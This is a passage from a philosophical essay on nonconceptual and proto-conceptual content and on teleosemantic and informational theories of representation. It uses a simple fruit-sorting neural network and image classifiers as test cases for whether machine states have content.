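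Heck (2000), in *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"*, argues that a version of Evans's view escapes these objections by denying that reasons must always be conceptual. A nonconceptual state might also be consistent with a belief or make it more probable. The walker's map is not made of concepts, but it can conflict with her belief that the bridge is south of the mill. Heck also distinguishes the cup's looking yellow from the belief that it looks yellow. The woman's reason is the way the cup looks, so she doesn't first have to form a belief about her own experience.

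Christopher Peacocke explains the connection by arguing that part of what makes a concept the concept *square* is its link to a particular nonconceptual way of seeing squares. Someone who has the concept and sees a tile in that way is therefore rational to judge that it is square. She can also reflect on whether the way the tile looks is a good reason for her judgment. Brewer replies that this still doesn't explain how she recognizes the experience as a reason.

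Heck and Peacocke have a good answer to the claim that a nonconceptual state could never support a belief. Brewer's demand is harder to meet, but it concerns people who can reflect on their reasons. The fruit sorter has no beliefs that need support, so the argument gives no reason to deny that its states have nonconceptual content. Heck notes that people who think experience is wholly conceptual can accept nonconceptual content in states that are not experiences, because they are concerned with knowledge.

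### Infants and animals

Peacocke came to think that infants and animals provide the most important reason for believing in nonconceptual content. They seem to see much of what adults see, such as a brown tree in green grass. If they lack the concepts needed to describe that scene, their perceptions of it must have nonconceptual content. To the extent that adults share those perceptions, some of the content of adult experience must also be nonconceptual.

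One could accept all of this but deny that infants and animals lack the concepts. Studies of how long infants look at surprising events suggest that they expect solid objects to persist and to block other objects. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke credited them with an early concept of an object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many researchers think that such abilities are restricted to one subject matter. If an infant uses its representation of an object only to track things and cannot combine it freely with other representations, the representation fails Evans's test for concepts.

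Bermúdez and Macpherson argue that no creature without language has concepts. They say that a creature with a concept must be able to tell good inferences involving it from bad ones, which requires being able to justify at least some of them, and people justify inferences with words. If so, any content in an animal's states would be nonconceptual. A critic can answer that a creature might be sensitive to a good reason without being able to tell anyone about it.

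The argument also assumes that the best explanation of the behaviour mentions what the creature represents. This is plausible for a rat that finds its way home from an unfamiliar place. But the fruit sorter's behaviour follows from a formula with two weights and a bias, so anyone who knows the formula can predict every output without mentioning representation. A large network also has a formula, but the formula may have billions of weights, and a researcher might explain the network's behaviour better by describing what its states stand for.

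### States inside the visual system

Some states of the visual system never become experiences at all. In the theory of vision that David Marr published around 1980, an early stage of processing looks for edges by finding zero-crossings. Suppose a row of points in an image has these brightness values:

10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50.

The differences between successive values are 0, 10, 20, 10 and 0, and the differences between those are 10, 10, −10 and −10. This second set changes from positive to negative between the points with values 20 and 40, where the brightness rises fastest. That change of sign is the zero-crossing, and it often marks the edge of an object.

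If Marr is right, part of the visual system represents zero-crossings. Most people who can see have never heard of zero-crossings, so their visual systems would represent something they have no concept of. Linguists similarly credit speakers with unconscious knowledge of grammatical rules, and state those rules using technical concepts that most speakers lack.

Zero-crossing states are nonconceptual because they are cut off from the rest of a person's reasoning, not because they are unconscious. Her belief that the earth goes round the sun is also unconscious most of the time, but she needs the concept of the sun to have it. She can't combine zero-crossing states with what she knows about astronomy, or change them by learning that a picture is misleading.

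Raftopoulos and Müller propose a test in *The Phenomenal Content of Experience*: a state's content is nonconceptual if and only if perceptual processes extract it without any influence from the perceiver's concepts. Neuroscientists can investigate whether a state meets this test, but the test appears to be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which participants adjusted the colour of a pictured banana until it looked grey. They made it slightly blue, because a banana that really was grey still looked yellowish to them. Their knowledge of bananas had affected how the colour looked. But as Fiona Macpherson argues, someone with no concept of a banana could have the same kind of yellowish experience. So the fact that concepts influenced how an experience arose does not show that its content requires concepts.

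A more basic objection is that early vision has no real content. McDowell thinks that scientists describe its states only "as if" they had content. Other critics accept that the states have content but think they involve concepts. Crane notes that if any part of a content were a concept, the visual system would have the concept of a zero-crossing, even though the person would not. He rejects this definition because, on his view, having a concept requires more than having a state with parts, and concepts belong to thinkers.

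### Quantities that do not recombine

Under Evans's test, conceptual states must recombine freely, so any state that has content but cannot recombine freely is nonconceptual. Beck argues on this basis that animals' rough representations of quantity are nonconceptual, since an animal may be unable to represent 10 as fewer than 11 even though it can compare each with larger numbers.

One could answer that such an animal never represented exactly 10 or exactly 11. It may instead have had rougher concepts, such as "about this many", which do recombine with one another. The missing thought would then involve concepts the animal lacks, so its failure to have the thought wouldn't violate the generality constraint. The dispute then depends on how precisely we should describe what the animal represents, and its choices between pairs of quantities may fit both descriptions.

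Heck suggests that visual experience may break the same constraint. Suppose someone looks at a square array of a hundred patches in various shades of blue. Two neighbouring patches may look the same colour to her. If the matching patches are in opposite corners, she may be unable to say with any confidence whether they match, even in perfect light. Perhaps vision can represent two surfaces as the same colour only when they are close together. By contrast, anyone who can think that her laptop is grey and that her car is grey can easily notice that she thinks the same thing about both. Heck offers the claim about vision as a possibility for psychologists to test.

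Unlike the argument from shades, these arguments don't require the bearer to have any concepts. They depend on whether states with content recombine. A network's states could also fail to recombine, but this would show that they have nonconceptual content only if they have content at all. The positions of a kitchen scale's needle don't recombine either, but that alone doesn't show that they have nonconceptual content.

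### Could a creature have content and no concepts at all?

The customer at the paint chart lacks a concept of red27 but has thousands of other concepts. According to the autonomy thesis, a creature could have states with nonconceptual content without having any concepts. Sanhueza Rodríguez points out that one can accept the state view without accepting the autonomy thesis, since a person's perceptions might not depend on any particular concept even if every perceiver must have some concepts.

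In 1992 Peacocke argued that the autonomy thesis is false. His argument concerns states that represent where things are:

1. A creature's states have genuine spatial content only if it grasps its surroundings in a minimally objective way, as more than a series of passing stimuli.
2. This requires the creature to build up and revise a single picture of its surroundings, and to recognise places when it returns to them.
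3. It can't do that without representing its own changing position.
4. It can't represent its own position without at least a rudimentary concept of itself.

The conclusion is that a creature with no concepts could not have states with genuine spatial content.

Bermúdez accepted that spatial awareness and awareness of one's own position depend on each other, but he denied that the latter requires a concept of oneself. A rat running along a wall gets information about its own movement from the way the wall sweeps past its eyes. It can use this information to keep track of where it is without any thought of the form "I am here". Bermúdez calls such an ability a nonconceptual point of view. Peacocke defended his argument in a 1994 reply, but by 2002 he had accepted the autonomy thesis. He agreed that the abilities he had described do not require a concept of oneself, and added that they do not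 require any first-person notion.

This removes an obstacle for concept-free systems, but it offers limited support for crediting the fruit sorter with content. Bermúdez defended the autonomy thesis by describing a creature that moves around, keeps track of places and registers its own position, and the fruit sorter does none of these things. A robot that mapped an orchard and found its own way back to a tree would be closer to Bermúdez's rat, although a critic could still ask whether the map represented anything to the robot itself. The thesis also states only that content without concepts is possible, so a person could accept it for rats and deny that any existing network is an example.

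### A network with no concepts

Networks can respond to differences that no person could see, but this doesn't show that they have nonconceptual content. The argument from fineness of grain compares the shades that people see with the smaller number of colour concepts that they have, and the sorter has no concepts to compare. If its output has content, that content would be just as nonconceptual if the sorter recognised only two shades. Nor does a fine-grained response show that the sorter represents the exact shade. If the redness of the first fruit rises from 0.90 to 0.91, the sorter's output goes from 0.832 to 0.838, but an increase in softness from 0.50 to 0.52 would have produced the same change.

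That leaves the autonomy thesis and the argument from subpersonal states, which are closely connected. Marr's zero-crossings occur in the visual systems of people who have concepts, whereas the fruit sorter is not part of any such person. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, anyone who thinks that processing stages like Marr's could carry content in a creature incapable of conceptual thought must also accept the autonomy thesis.

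The visual system nevertheless gives a reason to accept the thesis in cases like this. If the content of a zero-crossing state never depended on the person's concepts, removing those concepts should leave the content unchanged unless something else that fixes it also changes. On one approach the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the function of the processing stage fixes the content. Evolution selected the stage to respond to edges, so it works correctly when it responds to an edge and incorrectly when it responds to a sudden change in light that no edge caused.

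An engineer could build a camera that does the same calculation on the same brightness values. It would find the same zero-crossings and make the same apparent mistakes, but it would have no evolutionary history. If that history gives the human state its content, the camera's state could have the same content only if its design or training provided it.

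## Content that is not a proposition, and states that come close to concepts

The camera that calculates zero-crossings has no concept of an edge. If its state has any content, the content might still be that an edge lies between the third point and the fourth, and that is either true or false, as a proposition is. So a state can have nonconceptual content that is also propositional. Whether content is conceptual depends on the concepts that its bearer needs, or on whether the content consists of concepts. Whether it is propositional depends on its form. The two distinctions give four combinations, and philosophers dispute some of the examples:

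| | Conceptual | Nonconceptual |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional | A fruit seller's belief that a pear is ripe | Any belief or perception, if its content is a set of possible worlds |
| Non-propositional | Admiration for Sherlock Holmes (contested) | Seeing how the surfaces in an orchard lie |

Stalnaker's account, on which contents are sets of possible worlds, puts even ordinary beliefs in the top right cell. Suppose that only two things can vary, whether a pear is ripe and whether an apple is. There are then four possible worlds, and the content of the belief that the pear is ripe is the set of the two worlds in which it is ripe. This set counts as a proposition because it determines when the belief is true, but no part of it is a concept of pears or of ripeness. Some differences between thoughts disappear on this account. For example, "bachelors are unmarried men" and "unmarried men are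 unmarried men" have the same content because they hold in exactly the same worlds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

Kaufmann (2026) offers a narrower candidate for the same cell in *Evolutionarily primitive social entities*. Before a group hunt, a chimpanzee in the Taï Forest may anticipate its role in driving prey towards another member of the group. Kaufmann argues that such an intention has nonconceptual content. She adds, following Neil Sinhababu, that a state could have a propositional format without conceptual content.

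Admiration for Holmes may be an example of the opposite combination. An admirer needs some concept of Holmes, but we describe the attitude with the name "Holmes" rather than a that-clause. A philosopher who thinks all attitudes are propositional will reply that the admiration consists of beliefs and desires, such as the belief that Holmes is clever.

### Filling the space around a perceiver

Christopher Peacocke has worked out in detail what a content without concepts could be. He calls it scenario content, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how to specify it:

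1. Choose an origin and axes centred in the perceiver's body, such as the middle of the chest and the directions ahead, left and up.
2. For each point that the perceiver can just tell apart from its neighbours, say whether there is a surface there. If there is, give its orientation, solidity, hue, brightness and saturation.
3. Collect all the ways of filling the space around the perceiver that agree with this description. That collection is the content.
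4. The experience is correct if the actual surroundings match one of those ways.

In a very simplified case, three points lie in a line ahead of a gardener. Each can be empty or hold a red or a green surface, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of filling the line. The first point looks empty to her, and the second appears to hold a red apple, which hides the third. Three of the 27 ways fit her experience, one for each possible state of the hidden point. Her experience is incorrect if the apple is green but lit by a red lamp. She needs no concept of an axis or of saturation to have this experience, and she sees how far away the apple is without seeing the distance in inches or centimetres.

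Scenario content is a set of ways of filling the space around a perceiver, so it looks like one of Stalnaker's sets of possible worlds, restricted to that space. Anyone who counts every correctness condition as a proposition will count scenario content as propositional. It is non-propositional only if a proposition has to pick something out and attribute a property to it, as "the apple is red" does. A scenario specifies surfaces at points without singling out an apple.

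Scenario content also leaves out some of how things look. A square tile standing on one corner can look like a tilted square or an upright diamond, although the same surfaces fill the same points either way. Peacocke accounts for the difference with a second layer, proto-propositional content, which contains objects, properties and relations but no concepts of them. The perceiver sees the tile as symmetrical about the lines that bisect its sides when it looks like a square, and about the lines that bisect its angles when it looks like a diamond. She can see this without having the concept of symmetry.

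Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, argues that these ways of seeing are part of what an experience represents. When someone thinks of next Thursday with trepidation, the trepidation doesn't help determine which day she has in mind, but the way a shape looks does help determine which shape her experience presents as being there. Peacocke also distinguishes ways of seeing from concepts. Someone can rationally judge that a floor plan is square without judging that it is a regular diamond, so by his test "square" and "regular diamond" are different concepts. A child could see the tile in either way before acquiring either concept.

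Michael Tye explains the experience of the tile without appealing to ways of seeing. He suggests that the experience represents the tile as square in both cases, and also as tilted in one and upright in the other. Tye and Peacocke agree that the content is nonconceptual, so a network could have such content on either account.

The waterfall illusion, in which something appears to be moving and not moving at once, is a harder case for Peacocke. Tim Crane used it to argue that perception is nonconceptual, on the grounds that the content of a belief has to be consistent. No way of filling space contains a rock that both moves and stays still, so if scenario content included motion, the collection for this experience would be empty. Stalnaker's set of worlds would be empty too. Neither account would then distinguish the illusion from any other impossible experience.

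The fruit sorter has no scenario content, because its two inputs carry no information about where anything is. An image classifier, such as one that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, receives a layout, since its input gives the colour at each point of the picture. But the layout is flat, and the classifier's label doesn't place any surface at a distance from a perceiver. A network that estimated the distance to every visible surface would come closer to having scenario content. Its output could describe how surfaces are arranged in front of the camera, and would be incorrect if it placed a wall two metres away when it was really five.

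### Iconic perception

In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), Ned Block argues that perception is iconic, nonconceptual and non-propositional. In an iconic representation, differences between states of the vehicle mirror differences in what they represent, as a taller column of mercury in a thermometer represents a higher temperature. The word "hot" isn't iconic, since it looks the same however hot the day is. Block thinks that a perception is more like the phrase "that red apple" than the sentence "that apple is red", and that it can be more or less accurate without stating anything.

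Fred Dretske drew a related distinction between analog and digital forms of information. The sentence "the apple is red" carries no information about the shade, whereas a colour photograph can't show that the apple is red without showing a particular shade. This makes it plausible that much of vision is iconic, but it doesn't show that all of it is. Quilty-Dunn, who thinks people track objects with representations made of concepts, can accept that other parts of vision work like pictures.

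The fruit sorter's output is a little like the mercury, since it rises as the fruit gets redder or softer. To find an error in it, we have to know what it mirrors. If it mirrors ripeness, the outputs misrepresent two of the fruits by putting them in the wrong order, since the ripe fruit that stays green has an output of 0.31 and an unripe fruit with a red blush, at (0.5, 0.3), has an output of 0.40. If it mirrors only the weighted sum of redness and softness, the order is right, and only a faulty sensor could make it wrong.

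In an image classifier, the best candidates for iconic states are near the input. *Concepts, Proto-Concepts, and Shades of Reasoning in Neural Networks* (Augello, Gaglio and colleagues, 2018) describes how convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, process a picture. Small filters sweep across the image, and each produces a map of how strongly it responds at every position. Later layers shrink these maps, and the last ones combine the features into a score for each class. An early map keeps the layout of the scene, so a map of edges could be inaccurate in one corner, for example where a scratch on the lens produced a response. The final scores for "cat" and "dog" don't keep this layout, so they might mirror how catlike a picture is but not where the cat is. An account of the classifier's content may therefore have to treat its layers differently.

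### States that describe and direct at once

When a hen finds food she calls, and her chicks run to her. In 1995 Ruth Millikan argued that such a call both describes a situation (there is food here) and directs an action (come here). She named such signals and inner states "pushmi-pullyu representations", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. The chicks don't have to work out what to do by combining a belief about food with a desire to eat. Millikan regards states that only describe or only direct as more advanced, because a creature has to combine them before it can act on them.

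A state with both descriptive and directive content can be false because there is no food, or unfulfilled because the chicks stay where they are.

A high output from the fruit sorter could both describe ("ripe fruit here") and direct ("open the ripe chute"). If an unripe fruit produces a high output, the description is false even though the chute opens. If a ripe fruit produces a high output and the chute jams, the description is true but the machine doesn't carry out the direction. An image classifier that only prints "cat" on a screen has no such link to action. At most, its output describes the picture, and the person who reads the label decides what to do.

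The same treatment would give the thermostat's bent strip the content "the room is cold, so turn on the boiler". A fixed link from a state to an action therefore isn't enough for content, unless we accept content almost everywhere. Millikan doesn't claim it is, since in her theory both the descriptive and the directive content depend on what the mechanisms that produce and use the state were selected to do by evolution, learning or design.

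### Thoughts tied to the moment

Other proposals concern creatures that do more than react but don't think as speakers do. The British philosopher Michael Dummett called some of their states proto-thoughts. People have them too. One of his examples is a driver who sees an oncoming car, estimates its speed and path, and moves over in time. She need not put this into words, and she can be wrong, for instance if she sees enough room to pass when there isn't. She can't separate a proto-thought from the situation on the road and return to it later at home.

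Dummett holds that nobody can grasp a full thought without grasping it as made of parts that could occur in other thoughts (*Orígenes de la filosofía analítica*, the Spanish edition of the book in which he discusses proto-thoughts). A proto-thought doesn't have to meet this condition.

The fruit sorter's states are also tied to the moment, but that is not enough to make them like those of Dummett's driver, since a doorbell's ring is tied to the moment too. The driver anticipates where the other car will be and adjusts what she does. The sorter doesn't anticipate anything, and neither does an image classifier, which gives one answer to one picture. A network that predicted the paths of nearby cars and steered around them would be a more serious candidate. Its state would be incorrect if it treated a gap as open when the gap was about to close.

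Adrian Cussins judges proto-thoughts, states that come close to conceptual thought, by whether they succeed, and reserves truth and falsity for full thoughts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the content of an animal's experience depends on what the animal can do. A squirrel might see a branch as something it can jump to without representing the branch as part of an objective world, which exists regardless of what anyone can do. The squirrel's proto-thought succeeds if it lands on the branch and fails if it falls.

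Cussins paired this account with connectionist networks, as neural networks were often called at the time. In *The connectionist construction of concepts* (1990), he argues that classical cognitive science explains the mind by relations between concepts, and that such explanations are wrong for connectionism. A network can produce skilled behaviour without containing a symbol for each concept an observer would use to describe it, so networks seemed suitable for implementing abilities that come before concepts. This doesn't mean that every network has ability-based content.

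Sorters and classifiers are poor examples of systems whose content is not a proposition. A fruit sorter can only send fruit down a chute. If this counts as an ability, the content would be something like "to be let through", and the action could succeed even when the proposition "this is ripe" was false. For example, an unripe pear sent down the ripe chute may ripen in the lorry and sell well. But that success is the grower's, and the outcome is no better or worse for the machine. An image classifier can't even move the things it sorts. Its label succeeds only by being correct or by being useful to the reader, and neither is an ability of the classifier's own.

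José Luis Bermúdez doubts that success alone can explain content. He describes animals and infants as having nonconceptual states that are properly true or false and can serve as objects of "proto-beliefs" and "proto-desires". In later work he credits animals without language with simple forms of inference. His account explains more of what clever animals do, but it also requires more of them, and a machine with one fixed response is further from meeting its requirements.

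### Protoconcepts

Parthemore (2014), in *The Case for Protoconcepts*, argues that people are born with a few protoconcepts, or forerunners of concepts, from which they develop all their concepts by interacting with the world. The three basic ones are proto-objects, proto-happenings and proto-properties, which correspond roughly to nouns, verbs and adjectives in English. He adds a few others, including proto-time and two kinds of proto-space. He holds that protoconcepts are too few to combine into endlessly many thoughts and too general for anyone to revise, and that people cannot control them.

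A learned discrimination cannot be a protoconcept in this sense. The fruit sorter got its weights from training, and further training could revise them. Parthemore also rejects content in mere parts of a creature, so a layer of an image classifier would not qualify either. The nearest thing to a protoconcept in such a classifier is its design before training. Because an engineer makes each filter sweep across the whole picture, the network treats a pattern in one corner like the same pattern in another. One could compare this to a built-in sense of space, but it is hard to say what would make it incorrect, since it applies to every picture. Parthemore's protoconcepts have a similar difficulty. He says each one reliably tracks what it is meant to track in the environment, so a baby that treated a shadow as an object could count as making an error. But the more contexts a protoconcept applies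 to, the fewer such errors there can be.

Steven Horst's *How (not) to give a theory of concepts* is more favourable to learned discriminations. It treats human concepts as continuous with "protoconceptual ancestors" in other animals. Because an important function of concepts is to make distinctions, Horst describes the human conceptual apparatus as largely a "discrimination engine". He thinks that neural networks realise the discriminations that creatures learn. The fruit sorter and the image classifier would both be simple engines of this kind. However, Horst warns that a collection of simpler abilities would very likely not fully account for human concepts. A discrimination can also be wrong only relative to a standard. A classifier that puts a photograph of a wolf among the dogs makes a mistake if it should be separating species, but not if it should be separating pointed muzzles from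 flat faces.

Augello and colleagues define proto-concepts by the way they sort. A concept in their strict sense applies to things that share a property, as "prime" applies to numbers. A proto-concept applies to things that resemble certain examples, which they call stereotypes. If the stereotypes are s₁ to sₙ and d measures distance, the class belonging to sᵢ is

{x : d(x, sᵢ) < d(x, sⱼ) for every j ≠ i}.

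Each thing is grouped with the nearest stereotype. If someone takes a shark and a mullet as stereotypes of fish and looks for what they have in common, the resulting class may be animals that live in water and have fins or scales, which wrongly includes whales.

Error is hard to define in the case of the whale. Classifying it with sharks is wrong by a zoologist's standard, but the whale does resemble a shark, and the proto-concept requires only resemblance. The same problem arises for Konrad Lorenz's goslings, which saw a man soon after hatching and followed him as a parent. He matched their stereotype perfectly, so we can say they made a mistake only if we think the stereotype is supposed to pick out geese.

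The fruit sorter doesn't compare fruit with stereotypes, even if it sometimes gives the same result. If the stereotypes are the two fruits from its training steps, a ripe one at (0.9, 0.5) and an unripe one at (0.2, 0.4), then a new fruit at (0.6, 0.2) counts as ripe, because it is 0.42 away from the ripe fruit and 0.45 away from the unripe one. The sorter with its original weights scores it 0.45 and treats it as unripe. Other stereotypes reproduce the sorter's boundary exactly, such as a ripe fruit at (0.9, 0.7) and an unripe one at (0.1, 0.3). But the pair (0.7, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.4) gives the same boundary, as do countless others, and nothing in the machine favours one pair. An image classifier is much more complicated, but it too applies its weights to a new picture and doesn't need the old ones. Augello and colleagues suggest that such networks classify by the stereotypes in their training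 data, and leave to future work whether the resulting classes match proto-concepts.

They also argue that if a proto-concept is just an ability to make the right distinctions, a network can have one without representation or intentionality. They conclude that either proto-concepts require more than this ability, or we must change our traditional idea of the mind. Their description of convolutional networks shows that these networks can sort without language, but not that they sort without representing anything, because someone who thinks the activation maps have content can accept the whole description.

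### A kind of content or a gap in the theory

A sceptic could say that "proto-conceptual" is a name for whatever lies between a reflex and a thought, and that nobody has shown that a single kind of content lies there. The proposals differ in almost every other respect. Parthemore's protoconcepts are innate, while a network learns its discriminations from examples. Cussins's proto-thoughts succeed or fail, rather than being true or false like the contents that interest Bermúdez. For networks there are further candidates, such as Florian Boge's "concept proxies". Parthemore acknowledges that neither experiments nor logic prove that protoconcepts exist. He defends them as a way to bridge an explanatory gap between the nonconceptual and the conceptual, if there is one. Such a gap would not be evidence for any particular way of bridging it. Philosophers who disagree about where concepts begin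 will also disagree about what comes just before them.

The best reply starts from Dreyfus's challenge to show how conceptual capacities grow out of nonconceptual ones. Hutto, in *Nonconceptual content and objectivity*, notes that those who think even basic perception is conceptual have a heavy burden in explaining where concepts come from. If concepts develop in stages, we need to describe those stages, and we can do so by listing which abilities are present and which are missing. Biologists describe a tadpole by its gills and tail, not just as something that isn't yet a frog. Similarly, saying that an animal can sort new things into kinds but can't use the result when those things are absent gives a definite description that an experiment could prove wrong.

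I find no weakness in that reply as a defence of intermediate states, but it doesn't yet show that an intermediate kind of content exists.

Given Heck's distinction between states and contents, the driver's proto-thought and the judgment she later puts into words might both represent that there was room to pass, even though she can do much more with the judgment. Toribio would object that different abilities bring different contents. Peacocke and Cussins don't need Toribio's argument, because Peacocke says what proto-propositional content consists of and Cussins replaces truth with success.

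Neither of their accounts fits the fruit sorter, which registers no layout and has nothing to gain from success. The sorter can classify new fruit, but it can't use its "ripe" state for anything else. Calling that state proto-conceptual is a fair description of the machine's abilities, but it doesn't explain what the state represents or what would make it wrong.

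## When a discrimination represents something

Suppose a red rubber ball rolls onto the belt of the original fruit sorter. Its redness is 0.95 and its softness is 0, so its score is 3.8 + 0 − 3 = 0.8 and the output is about 0.69, which sends it down the ripe chute. The grower will call this a mistake, but as with the ripe fruit that stays green, the output was incorrect only if it was about ripeness and not just about a mixture of redness and softness.

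Theories of content are meant to explain what settles cases like this. Most were first developed for people and animals, but any system could meet or fail their conditions.

### Information

The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever it carries information about. Fred Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a summary of his 1981 book, gives a strict definition of information in terms of probability. A signal carries the information that something is F if the probability that it is F is exactly 1 given the signal, and would be lower without it. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading makes this certain. The connection must also be lawful. If your phone rang whenever a stranger's did, but only by coincidence, its ringing would carry no information about the stranger's calls.

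Dretske gives several reasons for requiring a probability of 1. One is that he thinks information should survive a chain of copies in which every link passes it on. If 0.91 were enough, a signal could be right with probability 0.91 and a copy could match the signal with probability 0.91, but the copy might be right about the original condition with a probability of only about 0.83. To make the standard possible to meet, he treats some background circumstances as fixed, such as the gauge's spring not breaking.

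Information in this sense can't be false, so it can't be all there is to content. Dretske compares false information to a decoy duck, which isn't a kind of duck. If only fruit ever reaches the belt, and all the fruit that scores above zero is ripe, then a score above zero carries the information that the fruit is ripe. Once rubber balls can also turn up and score above zero, such a score no longer guarantees ripeness, and it stops carrying that information even when the item is a ripe fruit. It never carries the false information that a ball is ripe.

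A signal also carries many pieces of information at once. Any signal that carries the information that a figure is square carries the information that it is a rectangle and not a circle.

### The disjunction problem

Replacing certainty with ordinary causation doesn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a crude causal theory on which a state represents whatever causes states of its type. Suppose a woman sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The paper caused her mental representation of a cat, so on the crude theory that representation means "cat or crumpled paper", and she has made no mistake. Anything that causes an apparent error is included in the content. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the theory yields "A or B" where the content should be just A. In the same way, the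 sorter's high output would mean "ripe fruit or red ball".

Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, consider a looser theory, on which a belief has a certain content if the two are positively correlated. This allows for error, because the belief can still occur when its content is false. But correlation alone doesn't determine which content a belief has. Suppose 100 items pass along the belt: 50 ripe fruit, 40 unripe fruit and 10 red balls. The output is high for 45 of the ripe fruit, 4 of the unripe fruit and all 10 balls. A high output then raises the probability that an item is a ripe fruit from 0.50 to 0.76 (45 out of 59), and the probability that it is a ripe fruit or a ball from 0.60 to 0.93 (55 out of 59). Both contents are positively correlated with the output, but the correlation is stronger for the disjunction.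 Sober and colleagues identify circumstances in which natural selection would lead organisms to form a belief with the simpler content, so what selection favours matters on their account too.

### Functions acquired by learning

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because pumping is why hearts spread through the population. A diseased heart still has that function even when it can no longer pump. Teleosemantic theories explain content by functions of this sort. They hold that a state's content depends on the function that the state, or the system that uses it, acquired through selection or training. A state can therefore misrepresent, roughly as a diseased heart can fail to pump.

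Dretske takes this approach to belief. A patch of blue ink on a map means water, even if a careless mapmaker puts it in a desert, because mapmakers give blue ink the job of carrying that information. Nobody assigns jobs to the structures in a child's brain, but Dretske thinks these structures acquire jobs through learning. Adults show a child birds and other things and correct her, until something in her head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. If she then sees an aeroplane and says "bird", she misrepresents it.

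All water contains oxygen atoms, so one could ask why a child who has learned to recognise water hasn't learned a concept of oxygen instead. Dretske's answer is to test her on rust or air, which also contain oxygen. If she doesn't respond to them, she hasn't become sensitive to oxygen.

These examples support conflicting conclusions about the fruit sorter. It learned from labelled fruit, much as the child learned from birds, which suggests that its response to the ball is an error, like her response to the aeroplane. But we can also test the sorter as in the oxygen example, by trying it on things that are red but not ripe. It responds to the ball, which suggests that it learned to detect redness. By the same reasoning, the child's response to the aeroplane would show that she never learned to detect birds. Dretske needs some way to distinguish responses that reveal what a learner is sensitive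 to from responses that are mistakes.

In 1986 Dretske raised a similar difficulty about certain ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that steer them down towards sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to the surface water, where they die. The magnetosomes have then misrepresented that water if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but they were accurate if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske proposed that only a creature able to learn any number of new ways of detecting the same thing has states with determinate content. The fruit sorter doesn't meet this condition, since training changes its weights but never gives it a third input. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so even a lifelong learner uses a limited list of cues, and its states could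 be about the items on that list. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Dretske later dropped the condition for having content but kept it for content that explains behaviour.

His strict notion of information causes a further problem for machines that learn by correction. If a state must indicate ripeness with certainty while it acquires its function, it cannot occur with unripe fruit during that time. Training adjusts a network's weights after imperfect outputs, so it would be surprising if the network met this condition from the start.

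### The frog and the pellet

A frog snaps at small, dark things that move past it, including a pellet that someone flicks. Jerry Fodor argued that evolution can't settle whether the frog has misrepresented the pellet. If all the small, dark, moving things where frogs evolved were flies, snapping at such things was as useful as snapping at flies.

The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. The heart's thumping always went along with its pumping, but the thumping didn't help any animal survive. This answers Fodor's general point, but not the case of the frog, where both properties helped. Frogs got fed by detecting small, dark, moving things, and those things fed them because they were nutritious. A theory must therefore specify which part of this history fixes the content.

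Ruth Millikan works out what a state represents by looking at its consumer, the system that uses it. When a beaver splashes its tail, the consumers are the nearby beavers that dive for cover. In the frog, the consumer is the system that catches prey. Millikan asks what had to be true on the past occasions when using the state helped such systems survive and spread. There had to be food where the frog snapped, so the state means that there is frog food there, and snapping at a pellet is an error. The state need not have been right most of the time, only often enough to be worth having.

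Karen Neander works out what a state represents by looking at the system that produces it. Evolution can favour a visual system for entering a state in response to something only if that thing can cause the state. A fly's nutritional value has no effect on a frog's eye, so the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving, and responding to a pellet is not an error. Frogs can still misrepresent on this account. For example, a frog with a damaged thalamus, a part of the brain involved in vision, may try to catch the experimenter's hand. Neander also argues that the state is about the object rather than light or the image on the retina, because the visual system responds to light as a means of responding to the object.

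Paul Pietroski invented the kimu to show what is odd about Millikan's answer. These imaginary creatures are colour-blind until a mutation makes red things cause a brain state that they enjoy. They start climbing a hill each morning to see the red sunrise, and so happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction. But if someone plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly join them, and a kimu might not recognise a snorf directly in front of it. Millikan accepts this result. She points out that nutritional value is also invisible, and asks how else a tortoise could represent food.

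The kimu example suggests that Neander's account better describes what a creature can see, but Millikan's explains more directly why acting on the state was beneficial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that different ways of assigning content may suit different explanations. If so, the frog's state has no single content independent of the purpose of the person describing it. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, however, reports a consensus that none of the many proposed solutions is convincing. Withrington combines the two approaches by starting with a theory based on benefit and requiring that what a signal represents also be one of the causes of the signalling.

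These theories may agree about the fruit sorter even though they disagree about the fly. For Millikan, the nearest thing to a consumer is the mechanism that opens the chute. That mechanism is useful when the fruit is ripe, so responding to the ball is an error. Neander's theory may give the same answer, because ripening makes fruit red and soft, whereas being nutritious doesn't make a fly small and dark. If ripeness is the state of having ripened, the sorter could respond to ripeness by responding to redness, just as an eye responds to an object by responding to light. If "ripe" means sweet enough to sell, this argument fails, because sweetness doesn't make fruit red.

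### Success at a task

Nicholas Shea's theory of content, varitel semantics, starts from what a system achieves. Rupert (2021) sets it out in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a discussion of Shea's book of the same name. These achievements are task functions, outcomes that a system brings about robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances, and that some process has stabilised. That process can be evolution, individual learning, or the outcome's contribution to keeping the system going. The system's internal states can bear exploitable relations to the world, such as a correlation or a structural correspondence, like the match between distances on a map and distances on the ground. A state's content comes from whichever relation best explains how the system succeeded and why the success lasted.

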